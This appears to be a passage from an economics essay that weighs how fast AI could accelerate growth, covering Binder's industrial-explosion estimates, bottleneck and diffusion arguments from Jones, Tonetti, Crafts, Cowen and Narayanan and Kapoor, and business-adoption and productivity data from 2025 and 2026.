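The assumption of full automation matters more than any of the construction times. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder is fairly open about this in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he presents full automation as a question about technology that his tables can't answer.

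The economists Jones and Tonetti expect the tasks that people still do to slow growth for a long time. They estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has historically grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity, so automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines. But doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing less of another, so the remaining human work holds back output even after machines have taken over most tasks. In their model, growth accelerates, but very slowly.

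Binder answers with an example in which people still have to do one task in twenty. Workers from the other nineteen can move to that task, so output could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. If output doubled every year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to have learned the last task by then.

This reply is strongest for jobs that most people could learn quickly. If the remaining task takes years of training, the number of people who can do it won't rise twentyfold in four years. The reply also assumes that only one task remains, while Jones and Tonetti have in mind an economy that automates many tasks gradually.

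Hanson considered a similar case in which some jobs stayed human, so that human labor's share of output fell from 25% to 5% instead of to zero. The doubling time rose from 18 months to 27, and growth continued at that pace. Growth eventually stops in Binder's example because production needs people and machines in fixed proportion, whereas Hanson's formula lets extra machines partly make up for a shortage of people. If the true elasticity of substitution is well below 1, as Jones and Tonetti think, Hanson's 27-month figure is too optimistic for an economy that never automates those last jobs.

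### Permits

According to Forethought's podcast summary, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder's result of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. But in his more detailed delay estimate, which has separate figures for each sector, Binder assumes that AI eliminates regulatory time entirely.

A permit delay costs more the later it comes in a project. A company that applies for permission years before it needs a factory has little money tied up while it waits, but if the permit for a pipeline arrives two years after the rest of a power plant is ready, a great deal of capital sits idle. Growth at 0.7 a year would make such late delays extremely expensive, so investors would press governments hard to remove them.

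A government can also refuse permission. Binder doubts that refusals would stop growth for long, because production could move to a neighboring state or another country, and whoever allowed it would become much richer. Binder is probably right about the incentives, but the move would take time. Suppose a permissive country started with 1% of the world's industry and doubled it every 14 months, which is Binder's estimate with delays. It would need almost eight years to match the industry the rest of the world has now. It would also have to make or import everything the supply chain needs, including lithography machines, and the countries that make those machines could refuse to sell them.

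*Explosive growth from AI automation* defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year and gives several plausible reasons to doubt it will happen, including regulation and production bottlenecks. The review concludes that high confidence in such growth isn't warranted.

### Consumption

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. The reader argued that if people remain in control, production can grow only as fast as their demand for goods. Other readers replied that governments could keep building for an arms race or a vast ideological project. The first reader considered these special cases and not what people normally mean by economic growth.

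Ordinary demand might be enough to absorb the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is over three years of growth at one doubling a year, and new products would create further demand. Getting those goods to people who can't pay for them is a separate problem, especially if robots have taken their jobs.

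Growth also depends on people being willing to wait for their share of the output. Binder expects competition to keep investment high. In his example, two countries start with equal economies that could each grow at 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. But competition doesn't guarantee high investment, since voters may prefer higher living standards now.

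An economy that consumes more loses a smaller share of its growth to construction delays, because it grows more slowly. With an A of 0.8 and all output reinvested, a one-year delay reduces growth from 0.80 to 0.49 per year, a loss of about two-fifths. If people consume half the output, the same delay reduces growth from 0.40 to 0.30, a loss of about a quarter. At this slower rate, the economy doubles every two years and four months.

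## Why earlier copyable software did not speed up growth

An economy could double every year or two only if AI replaced almost every worker. Companies have been copying ordinary software for decades without causing such rapid growth. A spreadsheet program is as nonrival as a model's weights and costs as little to duplicate, yet American output per worker has grown by an average of only 1.22% a year since 2010, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). If cheap copying were enough to transform growth, it should have done so already.

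### What computers added to growth

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a mismatch economists call the productivity paradox. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) asked whether it was really a paradox, using growth accounting to compare information technology with steam and electricity.

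| Technology | Period | Percentage points of growth a year | Share of growth in GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1760–1800 | 0.008 | 4% |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.012 | 2% |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity (US) | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Information technology (US) | 1974–1990 | 0.69 | 30% |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 | 55% |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

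Even before 1990, computers added more to growth each year than steam did at its peak (about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870). Part of the gap exists because American statisticians adjust for improvements in computer quality, and nobody can make the same adjustment for steam engines. Removing the adjustments would cut the earlier computer figures by almost 0.2 points, but they would still be well above steam's and similar to electricity's. Crafts concluded that economists had expected too much too soon.

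Growth did speed up, but only temporarily. Revised figures that Crafts published in 2003 show that American labor productivity grew by 1.36% a year in 1974–1990 and 2.43% in 1996–2001. Without information technology's contribution, the rates would have been 0.68% and 0.64%, so information technology accounts for the whole acceleration.

Software contributed a fairly small part of this. Multiplying its share of income by its growth, using the 2001 figures, gives 0.12 points a year in 1974–1990 and 0.56 in 1996–2000, less than a third of information technology's contribution in either period. The rest came from computers, communications equipment and rapid progress in making chips.

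Crafts thinks new technologies add little to growth at first because they make up so little of the economy. AI may get past that stage quickly. Computer hardware accounted for about 1% of American income between 1974 and 1990, and its stock grew 29% a year, which added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. The stock of AI compute is growing about 2.7-fold a year. If it also accounted for 1% of income, it would add at least one percentage point by the same calculation. But it will reach that share only if companies find enough valuable work for AI chips, and finding valuable uses was the slow part of adopting electricity.

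### Electric motors and factory layouts

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor changed little. Jason Crawford, writing for Roots of Progress in 2024, explains that the big gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along the shaft, but they had to redesign the factory and its equipment first.

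The economic historian Paul David used this history in 1991 to explain why computers were taking so long to raise productivity. Electricity gave American growth its largest boost in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. Productivity in American manufacturing, after allowing for extra workers and equipment, grew by 0.5% a year between 1899 and 1919 and by 5.3% a year in the following decade. David and Gavin Wright attributed 2.4 percentage points of this to individual motors. Since manufacturing made up about 30% of the economy, that comes to 0.7 percentage points of national growth, most of electricity's total contribution in the 1920s.

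A shortage of motors doesn't explain the delay, because factories got most of their motors before they got most of the benefit. Crafts's figures imply that the capacity of electric motors in factories grew by about 19% a year before 1919 and only 8% a year afterwards.

### The productivity J-curve

Most of the investment in redesigning a factory doesn't appear as investment in national statistics. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to plan new methods and train the others. Measured output falls from $10 million to $9 million, so productivity seems to have dropped by 10%, although those ten people are building something valuable. Later all 100 return to ordinary work and produce $12 million. Productivity now seems to have jumped by a third, but the real improvement is 20%, and the company paid for it earlier by giving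 up $1 million of output.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. According to tutor2u, an economics teaching site, their 2021 paper explains much of why advances in AI hardly showed up in official statistics. The theory is hard to test, because unmeasured investment could explain almost any disappointing number. But Crafts cites company studies that found delayed gains from reorganizing work around computers.

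Trained staff and new procedures are a kind of capital that companies build slowly. Much of it depends on one firm's customers, equipment and people, so another firm can't simply copy it. A company that downloads a program still has to train its staff and change its procedures. This is a second reason, besides the need for chips and power, why copying software might not produce sudden growth.

### How long earlier technologies took

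Crafts estimates that steam had its largest effect on growth about 80 years after Watt's engine, and electricity about 40 years after its arrival. *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) describes the lag as substantial for those two technologies but not for information technology. If modern computing began with the first microprocessor in 1971, the boom of the late 1990s came about 25 years later.

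If the delay halved again, AI's largest boost would come around 2035, some 12 years after ChatGPT's release. Three cases are too few for a good forecast, especially since the starting dates are debatable. For example, steam's delay was about 140 years if counted from Newcomen's engine of 1712. Still, the delays have become much shorter, so the precedent of electricity doesn't mean AI must take 40 years.

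### The case that AI will spread slowly

Crawford expects AI to take decades, though he thinks it could eventually bring sustained growth above 10% a year. His main reason is that new technologies begin with a few suitable uses and need many improvements before they fit others. Farmers still plowed with horses two hundred years after Newcomen's engine, because steam engines were too heavy for the soil. Railways increased demand for horses at first, since people and goods still had to travel to and from stations.

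In 2024 Crawford listed AI's weaknesses as poor reliability, little memory and little ability to plan. By early 2026 many programmers were trusting coding agents with whole tasks. At least in software, then, some of these weaknesses had lessened in under two years, while a comparable list of improvements to steam engines took more than a century.

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI models, but in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) he argues that the economy around them will slow take-off. When some industries become much more productive, spending and workers shift toward the ones that don't, an effect called Baumol's cost disease. Suppose half of all workers make goods and half provide care, and people always want the two in equal amounts. If AI makes goods workers ten times as productive, total output rises only 1.8-fold, and about nine-tenths of the workers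 end up in care.

Cowen adds that people will become the weakest part of many teams. Ten times as many good ideas for drugs won't produce ten times as many medicines if regulators don't approve them any faster. He also points out that American growth has usually stayed close to 2% a year despite enormous changes in technology, and says he can't fully explain why.

He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. That is more than steam ever added in Britain and about what software added in America in the late 1990s. But after 30 years, an economy growing at 2.5% a year would be only about 16% larger than one growing at 2%, which is far short of an industrial explosion.

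The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most detailed version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to use them, and the slower process of adapting organizations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limits, and they expect the full transformation to take decades.

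In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that a developer can now give a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost instantly, whereas people in the 1990s had to wait until they could afford a computer and an internet connection. They think removing this wait speeds up diffusion only slightly, because people still have to learn what the capability is good for. Almost a year after ChatGPT got models that reason before answering, less than 1% of its users were using them on any given day.

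### When the software is a worker

The usual reply is that earlier software was a tool. A company that bought a spreadsheet program still had to teach its accountants to use it. If an AI system could do an accountant's whole job, the company could brief it much like a new employee, and companies routinely hire people without redesigning their offices.

AI could also do some of the reorganizing by studying how a department works, rewriting its software and procedures, and training the staff. If one copy learned to reorganize billing at a dental practice, its developer might be able to pass that skill to every other copy. Part of the capital behind the J-curve would then be as easy to copy as a spreadsheet program. AI also offers new methods of invention, as the IMF (2025) notes, and these could shorten the search for uses, which took so long with steam.

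This is why the historical record may be a poor guide. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that technologies like electricity usually transform economies very gradually, but argues that AI could be more revolutionary if it eventually replaces human labor. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. theahura suggests that developers could automate a new task by paying enough people to be recorded doing it, then training AI on the recordings.

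The reply is convincing where skilled work is lacking, but less so where an organization needs agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious. A million capable AI engineers could design a better system, but governments, airlines and controllers would still have to accept it.

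New firms can sometimes avoid this problem by organizing around AI from the start. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument from Citadel Securities that institutions will adopt AI slowly however fast it improves. If slow adopters lose their customers to faster rivals, the economy can change without every old company having to adapt. New firms can displace old ones more easily in online retail than in hospitals or electricity supply, where they need licenses and expensive buildings.

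Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. In July 2026, Narayanan repeated this exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*, but said no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay responding to the two, argues that even a slow transformation could be unlike any before it.

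### Adoption and productivity in 2025 and 2026

Programming is the closest thing so far to a test of the reply, because agents can complete whole tasks and programmers can run the code to check it. Coding agents boomed within about a year of Claude Code's release, whereas electricity took forty years. The speedup in Anthropic's research, whatever AI's exact share of it, suggests the gains can be large as well as quick. But AI companies employ experts in the technology and can change their methods without asking anyone.

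Growth has also sped up in the broader information sector. The FRED Blog reports that the sector's output per worker rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.68% since 2010. But the sector includes data centers, where adding servers raises output even if no one works better. The sector employs only 1.8% of American workers. If it produces about 5% of GDP, its extra growth added roughly 0.3 points to national growth in output per worker.

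In the rest of the economy, many firms use AI, but few use it much. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) reports that use on the new measure rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% around the start of October 2026. At that rate, use doubles in about 21 months. That is fast for a business technology, but the stock of AI chips is growing more than twice as fast.

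Large companies are further ahead. In the October data that Willison (2026) charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) got a higher figure, 69%, from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Yet the executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is close to Cowen's half a point a year.

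Most companies also still treat AI as a tool. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* describes Census research in which two-thirds of businesses using AI mainly used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported that it had reduced jobs. This is evidence against the idea that AI is already spreading like a new workforce. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could do whole jobs outside programming, and the surveys were mostly too early to capture the coding boom of 2026.

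National productivity has improved, but not dramatically. Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which is faster than the average since 2010 but slower than in the late 1990s. AI may not be the main cause, since Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) notes that productivity has been growing consistently since the pandemic. Companies have also been hiring little, and productivity rises whenever they produce more without adding staff, whether or not AI is the reason.

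Physical production shows even less change. In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in business overall but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary widely, so the gap may not last, but we would expect such a gap if AI mostly helps with office work.

Health care businesses use AI despite regulation, but in more limited ways. According to Kent Applied, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses were using it by early October, a higher share than the average for all businesses. In a survey of American doctors that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, most used AI in some way, often to transcribe notes, but only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

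AI has been tried longest in radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, points out that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. He adds that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any particular task. A hospital that copies the model still needs someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis.
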